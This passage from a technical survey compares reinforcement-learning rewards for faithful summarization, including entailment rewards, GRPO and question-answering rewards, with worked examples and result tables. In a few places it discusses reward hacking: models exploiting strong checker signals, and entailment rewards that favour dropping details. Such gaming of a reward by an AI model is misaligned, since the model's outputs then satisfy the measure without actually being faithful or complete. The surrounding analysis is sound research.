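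In the same year, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Ensure the Correctness of the Summary*, worked on compressing single news sentences. Their reward did use the source, since it was the probability that the source entails the summary, capped at the probability that the source entails the reference. They sampled edited versions of the reference rather than the model's own outputs, favouring those with a high reward, and trained the model on them in the standard way. This gave a ROUGE-L of 42.11, against 41.86 for a policy gradient with an entailment reward.

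Postgraduates also checked 500 summaries for wrong information. The share of correct summaries rose from 69.4 to 74.2 percent when the researchers both added the reward and trained part of the summarizer on an entailment task, so the reward's own contribution is unknown.

Both studies used the decomposable attention model to score entailment. In the 2019 reranking experiment, ordering summaries by this model's scores did worse than keeping the beam search order, so a reward based on those scores would probably have only a small effect on faithfulness.

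### Entailment against the source

By 2023, much better entailment models were available. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used the 11-billion-parameter model that had done well on whole texts in *TRUE*. Given the article and the summary, the model outputs "1" for entailment or "0" for no entailment. The reward is the log-probability of the "1".

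The summarizer was T5, at up to 11 billion parameters, after standard training on the XSum references. This starting model, which the paper calls the anchor, has the probabilities $p_0$, and the model in training has $p_\theta$. For a whole summary $y$ of an article $x$, the combined reward is

$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log P_{\text{entail}}(x,y) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{t} \log\frac{p_0(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}$$

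where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$, and the mixing weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.

The first term, the entailment reward, is zero for every token except the last, which marks the end of the summary, because the entailment model is designed for complete text. Since the reward is logarithmic, doubling the entailment probability always adds the same amount, whether the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.5 to 1. The summarizer can therefore learn something even from summaries to which the entailment model gives a very low probability.

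The second term is the KL penalty. It is negative when the model gives a token more probability than the starting model did, and positive when the model gives it less. Its average over the model's own summaries is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without this term, the model could learn to write any text that the entailment model scores highly, even text that is not a useful summary.

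Here is the calculation for one invented summary, "The council will close Mill Road bridge for repairs", with $\alpha = 0.1$. The entailment model gives this summary an entailment probability of 0.95, whose natural logarithm is −0.051.

| Token | $p_0$ | $p_\theta$ | Log of the ratio | KL part (× 0.1) | Entailment part (× 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council … bridge | same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
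| for | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.693 | −0.069 | 0 |
| repairs | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| end of summary | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.405 | −0.041 | −0.046 |

The total is −0.156. More than two thirds of it comes from the KL penalty, because the model now assigns a higher probability to writing "for" and to stopping early. An unfaithful summary would have a much lower total. If "until June" replaced "for repairs" and the entailment probability fell to 0.02, the entailment part alone would be −3.52.

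The mixing weight has a precise meaning if training reaches the maximum of this average reward. The probability of each summary is then proportional to

$$p_0(y \mid x)\; P_{\text{entail}}(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the exponent is 9, so a summary with an entailment probability of 0.5 becomes 512 times less likely than one with an entailment probability of 1, if the starting model gave both the same probability. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the exponent is 4 and the factor is only 16. The penalty preserves what the model had already learned about summarizing, because two summaries with the same entailment probability keep the relative odds they had under the starting model. Actual training does not fully reach this ideal.

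A reward given only at the end of a summary doesn't show which token was responsible for it. Roit and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the value network, to predict the total reward from an unfinished summary. If the prediction drops sharply after "until", the drop is attributed to that token rather than to the words before it. The value network began as a copy of the summarizer with a new last layer that returns one number. They trained only this network for the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps, because early updates based on bad predictions would have damaged a summarizer that already worked. They also found training more stable when they applied the sum of the KL penalties to the whole summary, which leaves the total in the table unchanged.

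The reward doesn't use reference summaries, so this stage of training needs only articles. This is a clear advantage on XSum, where most reference summaries are unfaithful. However, the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting model, which learned from those summaries.

### Results on XSum

The first column of figures shows the share of summaries the entailment model accepts. Q², a QA-based score, was not used in training. Coverage is the share of a summary's words that also appear in the article. All five models have 11 billion parameters.

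| Training | Entailed | Q² | ROUGE-L | Coverage | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.93 | 41.08 | 37.56 | 68.93 | 21.69 |
| Filtered references | 74.54 | 43.01 | 36.24 | 69.21 | 20.74 |
| Control phrases | 71.64 | 43.26 | 37.57 | 69.83 | 20.94 |
| RL, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 83.17 | 48.40 | 37.29 | 72.08 | 20.14 |
| RL, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 94.66 | 54.84 | 34.75 | 75.03 | 17.72 |

The rise from 63.93 to 94.66 percent shows that the optimization worked, but not that the summaries improved, because the model that produced these scores also provided the reward. The gain of almost 14 points in Q² is better evidence of improvement, and human raters also found more of these summaries fully supported.

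The methods in the second and third rows use the same entailment model in simpler ways. Filtering removes every training example whose reference the model classifies as not entailed, which leaves 60 percent of the XSum training set. The control-phrase method keeps all the examples but adds a phrase to the start of each article indicating whether its reference is entailed. When the trained summarizer is used, every article gets the phrase for "entailed". Both methods raised the entailment rate by 8 to 11 points but Q² by only about 2. Reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 0.2$ raised Q² by 7 points and kept ROUGE-L within 0.3 of standard training.

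A likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning scores the summaries the model writes, while filtering and control phrases apply the scorer to references written by journalists. Even a summarizer trained only on accepted references makes its own mistakes, and nothing in that training corrects them.

ROUGE-L fell by 2.8 points with $\alpha = 0.1$. As with lookahead, part of that fall is probably harmless, because the references contain unsupported details. The summaries also became 18 percent shorter. Coverage rose by 6 points, but the summaries did not turn into copies of the article, since a measure close to the average length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 words.

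There was less to gain on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries by the posters, because standard training already gave an entailment rate of 94.11 percent. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99.39 percent and Q² from 74.34 to 77.55, while ROUGE-L stayed the same. An earlier system whose reward came from human comparisons of summaries did about as well as standard training, with an entailment rate of 94.56 percent and a Q² of 74.19. Its summaries were also longer, at 37 words against 27, which gave them more room for errors. The model trained with reinforcement learning on TL;DR kept a small advantage over standard training when tested on CNN/DailyMail, with an entailment rate of 95.00 percent against 92.53 and a Q² of 71.08 against 69.52.

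Training took a lot of compute. One run of the largest model took about 17 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and the researchers ran 24 to find good settings. Once trained, though, the model does not need beam search, since sampling one summary is enough.

### What changed in the text

To see how summaries come to be classified as entailed, Roit and colleagues saved summaries of 200 articles every 4,000 steps during training with $\alpha = 0.2$. They studied 60 cases in which the entailment model's label changed between consecutive versions, mostly from "not entailed" to "entailed". The change to the summary was usually local and left the main clause intact. Some summaries changed in more than one way, so the categories of change overlap.

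| Change | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped a detail | 27 | Two people arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" are now just "arrested" |
| Changed the claim | 16 | An official no longer calls Boko Haram harmless but denies that it carried out an attack |
| Became more general | 13 | Astronauts who "landed in Florida" have now "returned to Earth" |
| Replaced a person or thing | 8 | A different footballer swore at fans (this flip was to "not entailed") |

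Dropping a detail was the most common change. Leaving out a detail that the article doesn't support removes an error, and the reader seldom loses a true fact, judging by the XSum outputs that Maynez and colleagues examined. Leaving out a supported detail can remove something many readers would want to know, such as the reason for an arrest. Roit and colleagues did not count how many of the 27 dropped details the articles supported, so their analysis can't separate corrections from losses.

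Entailment favours omission in either case. An article that entails "Two people were arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" also entails "Two people were arrested". An ideal entailment model would therefore never give the shorter version a lower probability, so adding a detail could lower the entailment reward but never raise it. The KL penalty is the only part of the reward that counteracts this, and it does so indirectly, by penalising the model for being briefer than it used to be.

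Thirteen summaries partly avoided the trade-off. "Returned to Earth" is less specific than "landed in Florida", but it still reports how the mission ended. The overall loss of information also seems tolerable, because human raters judged that the shorter summaries captured the article's main idea more often than summaries from standard training did. XSum is a favourable case, though, because so many details in its one-sentence summaries are unsupported. Training with the same reward could remove content that readers need from a summary of several paragraphs.

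### Penalty strength and temperature

Roit and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8 and sampling temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With a weaker penalty, more summaries were entailed by the article, but ROUGE scores fell, and the summaries were shorter and used more words from the article.

Higher sampling temperatures gave higher entailment rates and lower ROUGE scores. At a temperature of 1, the summarizer samples from its own probabilities, while at 0.1 it almost always picks the most probable token, so repeated samples for an article look alike. The researchers suggest that more varied samples let the model explore summaries further from the style of the references. If all the samples contain the same invented detail, the model can't learn from the reward that leaving it out would have been better.

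At the same penalty strength, low temperatures produced summaries with more words from the article but, oddly, a lower entailment rate. A summary can evidently reuse the source's words and still be unfaithful to it, as the deletion errors of 2019 had already shown.

One model in the results table used $\alpha = 0.2$ and a temperature of 0.3, while the other used $\alpha = 0.1$ and a temperature of 1, so the gap between 83 and 95 percent is not the effect of the penalty alone. Model size also matters. The smallest summarizer, with 220 million parameters, collapsed into very short summaries under settings that worked for the larger ones.

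### Group-relative policy optimization

A value network the size of the summarizer roughly doubles the number of weights to train. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, does without one. The model writes a group of $K$ summaries of the same article, and each summary's reward $R_k$ is compared with the rest of the group:

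$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

Here "std" is the standard deviation. Every token of summary $k$ gets the same advantage $\hat{A}_k$, positive or negative.

In the bridge example, the entailment scores of three candidate summaries can serve as rewards. Candidate A scores 0.965, candidate B, with its invented date, scores 0.53, and the uninformative "Buses will use Station Street" scores 0.97. The mean is 0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the advantages are +0.69, −1.41 and +0.72. Training correctly makes the unfaithful summary much less probable, but it most strongly reinforces the summary that omits the bridge's closure.

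Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward. If three faithful summaries score 0.960, 0.965 and 0.970, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. A difference that may be noise in the scorer then changes the model about as much as the difference between a true date and an invented one. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty has any effect.

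The full objective, as Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, write it, is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_k|}\sum_{t}\min\left[w_{k,t}\hat{A}_k,\; \text{clip}(w_{k,t},\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_k\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0)$$

The ratio $w_{k,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the summary. Clipping limits how far one batch of summaries can move the model. Once a token in a good summary has become more probable by a factor of $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ (1.28 in this study), raising its probability further does not increase the objective. The last term is the KL penalty, now weighted by $\beta$ and outside the reward.

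GRPO works with any reward that gives each summary a number. For example, *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewards topic overlap and suitable length but does not check faithfulness.

### Rewards for large language models

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the recent work most similar to the 2023 method. It uses a fixed entailment classifier as a GRPO reward, but its tasks are diagnosing heart conditions from hospital records and answering bar exam questions rather than writing summaries. To avoid one very long premise, the method combines the patient's main complaint and history with one other section of the record at a time. For each premise, it computes the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, and keeps the value furthest from zero.

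This reward penalizes neutral statements less than the 2023 reward does. A statement that the record neither supports nor contradicts scores about 0, halfway between the extremes, whereas the log-probability of entailment would be strongly negative. That would be a weakness for summaries, where most extrinsic hallucinations are neutral. Because the reward uses only the single strongest premise, one supporting section can also hide a contradiction elsewhere.

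The total reward in *EvidenceRL* gives entailment twice the weight of a correct diagnosis. For Llama-3.2-3B, the entailment-based score of the top three diagnoses rose from 47.6 to 78.2, and the F1 score for their correctness rose from 37.0 to 54.5. Supervised training on diagnoses with written reasoning also raised correctness, to 49.1, but lowered the entailment-based score to 36.5. The reward therefore changed how the model justifies its answers, at least when measured with the same kind of classifier used in the reward. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), which studies such rewards in medical question answering, found reward hacking only when the checker gave a strong signal. It places *EvidenceRL* in the safer, moderate range.

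For summaries, recent studies tend to check individual claims with a language model. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to turn doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes. GPT-4o splits the conversation and the note into short claims. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation entails, and recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note entails. The reward is the F1 score of precision and recall. Training uses GRPO with groups of three notes.

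Rewarding recall counteracts the pressure to omit information, because a note that leaves things out loses reward. The notes became both more faithful and more complete, according to the same measure that served as the reward. On the test conversations, precision rose from 84.4 to 89.9 percent and recall from 64.6 to 69.2 percent. On a second dataset the model had not trained on, precision rose from 88.6 to 90.8 percent and recall from 65.2 to 69.7 percent.

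The results of a held-out check were less clear. GPT-5 compared the trained model's notes with the untrained model's and preferred each about equally often for factuality, although the paper's abstract reports a higher preference for the trained model. GPT-5 did find fewer unsupported statements in the trained model's notes, and preferred them for completeness and brevity.

If the reward is the share of supported claims, a single error among twenty claims lowers it by only 5 percent, and the model can make up for the error by adding safe claims. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, instead give the full penalty to any answer in which at least one claim fails the check. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) found such an all-or-nothing reward more effective than a graded one for long answers checked against retrieved evidence, and reported that the answers stayed informative. In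 principle, though, an all-or-nothing reward gives the model more reason to leave claims out, because any added claim could forfeit the whole reward.

Yu and colleagues measured what a model can lose when it is rewarded only for faithfulness. They trained a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to mark unsupported passages, and used it to reward another copy of Qwen3-4B. A text with no marked passages earns 1, and any other text earns a negative reward equal to the share of its length that is marked. They trained one version of the summarizer on this reward only and a second on a reward for good writing only. The third version, HARPO, earns the writing reward only if its text has no marked passages, and its training moves gradually from creative writing to tasks that require faithfulness. The last two columns give scores on a general benchmark of difficult requests.

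| Training | Summaries with unsupported content | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 11.16 | 16.95 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.72% | 5.29 | 9.74 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 11.45 | 43.35 |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 12.35 | 27.54 |

With the faithfulness reward alone, unsupported content almost disappeared, but the summaries quickly became shorter and the model lost about half its score on hard prompts. Rewarding only good writing more than tripled the rate of unsupported content. HARPO kept nearly all the gain in faithfulness without the loss of other skills. Each figure comes from a single training run.

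The percentages in the first column come from the model that gave the reward. On summaries with human labels, this model detects only 61 percent of those with unsupported content. The true rates of unsupported content are probably higher, especially for the summarizers trained with this reward, because training doesn't penalize errors that the reward model misses.

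## What do question-answering rewards add, and what do they cost?

An entailment reward doesn't penalize a summary for leaving something out. A QA-based reward can, if some of its questions come from a text the summary should cover. It can also test facts one at a time, so it can score a wrong name separately from other facts. But training then needs at least one more model to write and answer the questions, which adds errors and computing time.

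### Checking against the source or against a reference

The designer of a QA-based reward chooses which text the questions come from and which text has to answer them. This choice determines what the reward measures:

| Questions from | Answered from | A low score means that the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Source | makes unsupported claims |
| Source | Summary | leaves out content of the source |
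| Summary | Reference | makes claims that the reference does not |
| Reference | Summary | leaves out content of the reference |

A test of faithfulness must take its questions from the summary and its answers from the source, as QAGS does. A reference summary is convenient because it is short and already selects the important facts, but it may be unfaithful to the source.

Suppose the reference for the bridge story is "Cambridge council will close Mill Road bridge", but the article never names the city. If a question asks which council will close the bridge, a summary that guesses "Cambridge" matches the reference. A reward based on the reference gives this guess a higher score than the faithful "The council will close Mill Road bridge", while a reward based on the article gives the faithful version the higher score. Such cases are common on XSum, where most references contain unsupported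 details.

### Early rewards for coverage

The first QA-based rewards measured what a summary covers. Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, trained a system that selects words and phrases from a news article. They made cloze questions by replacing a word in each sentence of the human-written summary with a blank. An earlier version, *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018), used one question per sentence. The 2019 version used up to ten per article, and its QA reward is the average log-probability of the correct answers:

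$$R_c(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(e_k^* \mid y, Q_k)$$

where $y$ is the extracted summary, $Q_k$ is a question and $e_k^*$ is the missing word. Other parts of the reward encourage word overlap with the human summary, unbroken stretches of text and a suitable length.

Some of these questions reveal little about the summary. When the blank replaced the main verb of a sentence, the answering model was right 34.9 percent of the time without any text and 36.3 percent with an extracted summary. Blanks for named entities were more informative, since accuracy rose from 15.8 percent without a text to 32.7 percent with the summary.

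ROUGE-1 on the CNN articles rose from 16.38 without reinforcement learning to 27.38 with a reward that included questions about named entities. That reward also included word overlap with the human summary, so the questions' own contribution is unknown. The study also can't show any effect on faithfulness, because the authors assume that extracted text is always faithful.

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to abstractive summaries in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*. They made questions by masking named entities in either the reference summary or the source article, and had a model answer them from the generated summary. One score is the F1 overlap between the model's answer and the true one, and the other is the probability the model assigns to the true answer. Questions made from the article don't require a reference summary,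 so the summarizer could also train on articles without one.

Their main reward combines ROUGE-L with both QA scores, computed on questions from the article. They fitted the weights to human ratings of readability and relevance. These are the results on CNN/DailyMail, with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE-L | QA F1 | QA probability | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
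| Standard | 37.44 | 14.91 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.60 | 13.64 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Combined reward | 37.94 | 15.19 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Combined reward, also on test articles without references | 37.96 | 16.17 | 42.14 | 6.89 | 6.80 |

The combined reward made summaries more relevant and kept them readable, while rewarding ROUGE-L alone produced text that often started reasonably but became meaningless. But the raters did not judge faithfulness, and the QA scores barely measure it, because an invented sentence lowers them only if it changes an answer to one of the questions about the article.

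### Multiple-choice questions about relations

Questions that ask only for names can miss an error in how the names relate. Huang, Wu and Wang (2020), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward*, therefore removed two connected names or phrases at once. From the reference "Federal Reserve increases interest rates", they made the question "___ increases ___" with four possible answers:

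- Federal Reserve, interest rates
- interest rates, Federal Reserve
- American economy, interest rates
- Federal Reserve, potential risks

The wrong answers swap the two phrases or replace one with a phrase from an important sentence of the article. Other questions remove the verb. The answering model reads only the generated summary. The reward is the average probability it assigns to the correct options, added to a ROUGE reward with a weight of 0.05. Multiple choice avoids penalizing a summary for wording an answer differently.

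The summarizer also received a graph of the people, things and events in the article. On the New York Times dataset, adding the cloze reward to the version with the best scores raised ROUGE-L from 47.43 to 48.26. Raters then looked for errors in summaries of 100 articles:

| Summaries | Content not in the article | Missing or wrong context | Wrong deletion or substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 21% | 10% | 10% |
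| ROUGE reward, no graph | 9% | 26% | 22% |
| ROUGE and cloze rewards, with graph | 23% | 14% | 9% |

The abstract reports fewer unfaithful errors, which is true of two of the three types. The third type, unsupported additions, more than doubled, to about the rate in the human-written summaries. The two systems differ in both the graph and the cloze reward, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the changes. But summaries with unsupported additions tended to get slightly higher cloze scores, which suggests this reward would do little to discourage them. Huang and colleagues point out that human writers add background knowledge, such as placing events in "Massachusetts" when the article mentions only Boston. Questions about such a summary reward the system for adding the same detail.

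### A reward that asks in both directions

In *Using Question Answering Rewards to Improve Abstractive Summarization*, Gunasekara, Feigenblat and colleagues (2021) wanted to reduce both invented and missing facts in summaries. They first trained a summarizer in the standard way, then calculated a reward for each summary it generated.

1. Generate questions and answers from the generated summary, and answer the same questions from the reference.
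2. Generate questions and answers from the reference, and answer the same questions from the generated summary.
3. Compare each pair of answers, and average the similarities.

The similarity between two answers is 1 minus d/n, where d is the smallest number of character edits that turn one answer into the other and n is the length of the longer answer. Using BERT to compare the answers by meaning was not significantly better.

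Their example comes from SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations in which they replaced names with tags. In the reference summary, person_1 and person_0 are visiting person_1's grandmother tonight, and person_0 is buying her some chocolate. In the generated summary, person_1 visits alone and person_0 buys chocolate and cake.

| Question | Questions from | Generated summary's answer | Reference's answer | Similarity |
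|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will visit person_1's grandma tonight? | Reference | person_1 | person_1 and person_0 | 0.381 |
| Who will buy her some chocolate? | Reference | person_0 | person_0 | 1 |
| When will person_1 visit her grandma? | Generated summary | tonight | tonight | 1 |
| What will person_0 buy for her? | Generated summary | chocolate and cake | chocolate | 0.5 |

The reward is (0.381 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.72. Omitting the visitor lowers it by 0.155 and inventing the cake lowers it by 0.125, so the reward penalizes omission and invention by similar amounts.

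Counting character edits is a crude way to compare answers. "June" and "July" have a similarity of 0.5, while "LA" and "Los Angeles" have only 0.18, so this method can penalize a wrong month less than a correct abbreviation.

The reward also uses very few questions. To limit computation, the researchers generated only one question per sentence, and they discarded answers longer than five words. That left an average of 2.5 question-answer pairs per summary on SAMSum and 1.4 on XSum, compared with 20 in QAGS. A single-sentence XSum summary may contain a name, a place, a number and a cause, and the reward would not check most of these.

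Training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model. The table gives scores before and after this stage. QA precision and recall come from QuestEval, which here compares each summary with a reference.

| Dataset and model | ROUGE-L | QA precision | QA recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum, BART | 44.06 → 46.20 | 40.93 → 43.10 | 35.98 → 41.56 |
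| SAMSum, PEGASUS | 44.76 → 47.04 | 46.64 → 47.89 | 36.89 → 38.96 |
| XSum, BART | 37.61 → 38.31 | 35.40 → 39.30 | 29.36 → 31.96 |
| XSum, PEGASUS | 39.43 → 41.06 | 38.12 → 41.30 | 32.69 → 34.24 |

All the scores improved, but they all measure agreement with the reference, as the reward does. QuestEval is a weak held-out scorer here because it also works in much the same way as the reward, by generating questions from both texts. ROUGE-L rose on XSum, whereas it fell when Roit and colleagues rewarded entailment by the source. The rise is a reason for caution because it suggests that the reward moved summaries closer to the references, perhaps including their errors.

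Some individual changes are clear corrections, though. In one SAMSum conversation, a speaker turns down an offer to be picked up. PEGASUS initially wrote that the other person would pick her up, but no longer did so after training. Human raters also preferred the trained models for factual consistency.

### QUALS: one model for questions and answers

QAGS makes the right comparison for faithfulness but is slow, because it runs several models in turn. In *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering*, Nan, dos Santos and colleagues (2021) estimated how long it would take to use in training. Scoring one summary for each of the 11,490 CNN/DailyMail test articles would take about 93.6 hours on one graphics processor. Their method needed scores for six summaries of each of the 287,112 training articles, which would take 584 days.

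Their replacement, QUALS, uses a single language model that writes a question and its answer together.

1. Generate 60 varied question-answer pairs from the summary.
2. Keep the pairs whose answer occurs in the summary. If several have the same answer, keep the most probable one.
3. Compute how probable each pair is given the summary, and how probable it is given the source.
4. Average the differences between the two log-probabilities.

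For a source $x$ and summary $y$ with $M$ remaining pairs,

$$\text{QUALS}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\ell(q_i,a_i \mid x) - \ell(q_i,a_i \mid y)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the log-probability per token, averaged over the question and the answer. The second term is there because a strangely worded question is improbable given any text, and subtracting its log-probability given the summary corrects for that.

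In one example, BART's summary mentioned the crash of "AirAsia flight 4U 9525". The article described an AirAsia crash but gave no flight number, and 4U 9525 was the Germanwings flight that crashed in the Alps. For the question about the flight's name, with the answer "4U 9525", the difference was −2.615, which means that each token of the question-answer pair was, on average, about 14 times less probable given the article than given the summary. For the question about which airline's flight crashed, with the answer "AirAsia", the difference was only −0.054.

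QUALS only computes the probability of an existing question and answer, so it doesn't have to generate an answer from the source. Scoring the CNN/DailyMail test set took 1.7 hours, about 55 times faster than QAGS. Scoring the whole training set, which has to be done before training the summarizer, still took 66 hours on four processors, or 11 days on one.

The questions are also noisy. One summary reported that the football manager Lee Clark had appointed Rob Wilson on a two-year contract. The model generated a question about when Clark had confirmed the appointment, with "two-year contract" as the answer. Such a pair is of little use for checking whether the summary is faithful.

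Nan and colleagues checked QUALS by grouping summaries by QUALS score and plotting each group's average QAGS score. The averages rose steadily, but individual QAGS scores within a group varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 on XSum on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that a steady rise is enough because their training method uses only the ranking. But that method ranks individual summaries, and averaging over a large group hides mistakes in those rankings.

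### CONSEQ: training toward good summaries and away from bad ones

The second part of the method, CONSEQ, builds two sets of summaries. The positive set starts with the references that have the highest QUALS scores, the top 30 percent on XSum and the top 50 percent on CNN/DailyMail. For the negative set, the summarizer writes six summaries of each article, and the method takes the lowest-scoring one, then keeps the bottom 30 or 50 percent of these. It then keeps only the articles that appear in both sets, so each has a high-scoring reference and a low-scoring generated summary. This leaves 48,809 training articles on CNN/DailyMail and only 6,492 of 203,540 on XSum.

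With $S^+$ for the positive set and $S^-$ for the negative set, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S^+}\log p_\theta(y\mid x) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S^-}\log\left(1-p_\theta(y\mid x)\right)$$

The first term makes the good references more probable, and the second makes the bad summaries less probable. If $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of a whole summary, the second term should have almost no effect, because that probability is already tiny. Presumably the researchers applied the term to each token, though the paper does not state this explicitly. Leaving the term out lowered the QAGS score on XSum from 34.36 to 31.92, so it did have an effect in practice.

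CONSEQ's positive examples are all references, so unlike a policy gradient, it never reinforces a good summary that the model wrote itself. It resembles filtering the references, except that it also uses the model's own errors as negative examples.

The table compares several versions, all starting from the same BART model. "Answer overlap" replaces the log-probabilities in QUALS with the F1 overlap between the answers from the two texts.

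| Training | XSum QAGS | XSum FactCC | CNN/DailyMail QAGS | CNN/DailyMail FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.77 | 23.64 | 82.84 | 68.33 |
| CONSEQ with ROUGE | 28.47 | 23.76 | 79.28 | 63.50 |
| QUALS, positive set only | 31.92 | 22.68 | 83.84 | 69.40 |
| CONSEQ with answer overlap | 32.76 | 22.75 | 84.97 | 70.54 |
| CONSEQ with QUALS | 34.36 | 22.42 | 84.75 | 72.83 |

Using ROUGE to build the two sets of summaries did not help, so the improvement in QAGS depends on the scorer and not just on contrasting the two sets. With QUALS, ROUGE-L fell only from 36.97 to 36.47 on XSum and stayed at about 41.2 on CNN/DailyMail.

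QAGS is not really a held-out scorer in this experiment, because the researchers designed QUALS to approximate it. FactCC is a better check, and its scores rose by 4.5 points on CNN/DailyMail but fell by 1.2 points on XSum. Nan and colleagues attribute the drop to FactCC itself, noting that it accepts only 21 percent of the XSum references. That isn't good evidence against FactCC, because even a perfect scorer would accept only about 23 percent, according to the annotations by Maynez and colleagues. FactCC's very weak correlation with human judgments on XSum is a better reason to discount it there. The automatic scores therefore leave the result on XSum uncertain, although on both datasets, human raters who saw a difference more often chose the trained model's summaries as more factual.

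The researchers also tried REINFORCE with the QUALS reward. After a few hundred updates, the summaries were unintelligible, and the question generator could no longer produce meaningful question-answer pairs from them. The paper doesn't mention using either of two safeguards that keep a model close to readable text: the KL penalty that Gunasekara and colleagues used with PPO, or the standard training loss that Scialom and colleagues mixed in. The failure therefore doesn't show that QA-based rewards are unsuitable for policy gradients.

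### Can questions show which words are wrong?

In the AirAsia example, QUALS gives a very low score to one question, whose answer is the invented flight number. A training method could use this score to make only "4U 9525" less probable. These studies instead all average the question scores into one score per summary, and CONSEQ then makes the whole summary less probable, including the correct words.

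When a question fails, the error can also be in the question rather than the answer. Another BART summary reported that a passenger, Paul Bramley, died when the co-pilot Andreas Lubitz "locked him out of cockpit", but Lubitz had locked out the captain. If a question asks who died when Lubitz locked him out, the answer "Paul Bramley" is right and the mistake is in the question. QUALS can still detect this mistake because it also measures the probability of the question's words.

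Entailment scores can be just as specific as question-answering scores. DAE gives a separate result for each grammatical link, and the value network used by Roit and colleagues estimates which token lowered the reward. Questions also have no advantage if the scorer often misses the error. In *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared scorers on the pairs of correct and incorrect sentences from the 2019 reranking study. QAGS scored the correct sentence higher in 72.1 percent of pairs. A RoBERTa entailment model did so in 89.8 percent when given only the relevant source sentence, and in 78.6 percent when given the whole article.

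Even a single reward per summary can help identify wrong words if the model writes several summaries that begin alike. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that GRPO is equivalent to a method that scores each shared beginning by the average reward of the outputs that continue from it. For example, two summaries might both begin "The council will close Mill Road bridge". One continues "for repairs" and gets a reward of 1, and the other continues "until June" and gets 0. The shared words get a score of 0.5, "for repairs" gets 1 and "until June" gets 0. This identifies the wrong words only if the samples diverge at the error.

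Long summaries also dilute the reward, because the usual GRPO objective divides each output's contribution by its length. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) avoids this in long clinical notes by using DAPO, a variant that averages over the tokens of all outputs together. Each token then has equal weight regardless of the note's length, but DAPO still doesn't identify which tokens are wrong.

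### Questions as rewards for large language models

Large language models can answer questions about a summary without special training, and recent rewards use them as readers. *MaxIM* (2026) trains a summarizer by reinforcement learning and uses a frozen model, one whose weights don't change, to answer five multiple-choice questions about a research paper from the summary alone. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1/3. The model can also choose "not enough information", which scores 0. A blind guess among the four other options has an expected score of

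$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

so guessing gains nothing on average. This addresses a weakness of the early cloze questions, which the answering model could often get right without reading anything. A summary that misleads the reader also scores worse than one that leaves the answer out. But this applies only to the five questions, and an invented detail that none of them touches costs nothing.

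*SUMONE* (2026), which summarizes the past interactions of an AI agent to serve as its memory, is closer to the cloze reward. It hides blocks of the history and has a frozen model reconstruct them from the summary. An LLM judge grades each reconstruction for precision $p_i$ (how much of it is correct) and recall $r_i$ (how much of the hidden block it recovers). The reward is

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}(r_i+p_i) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

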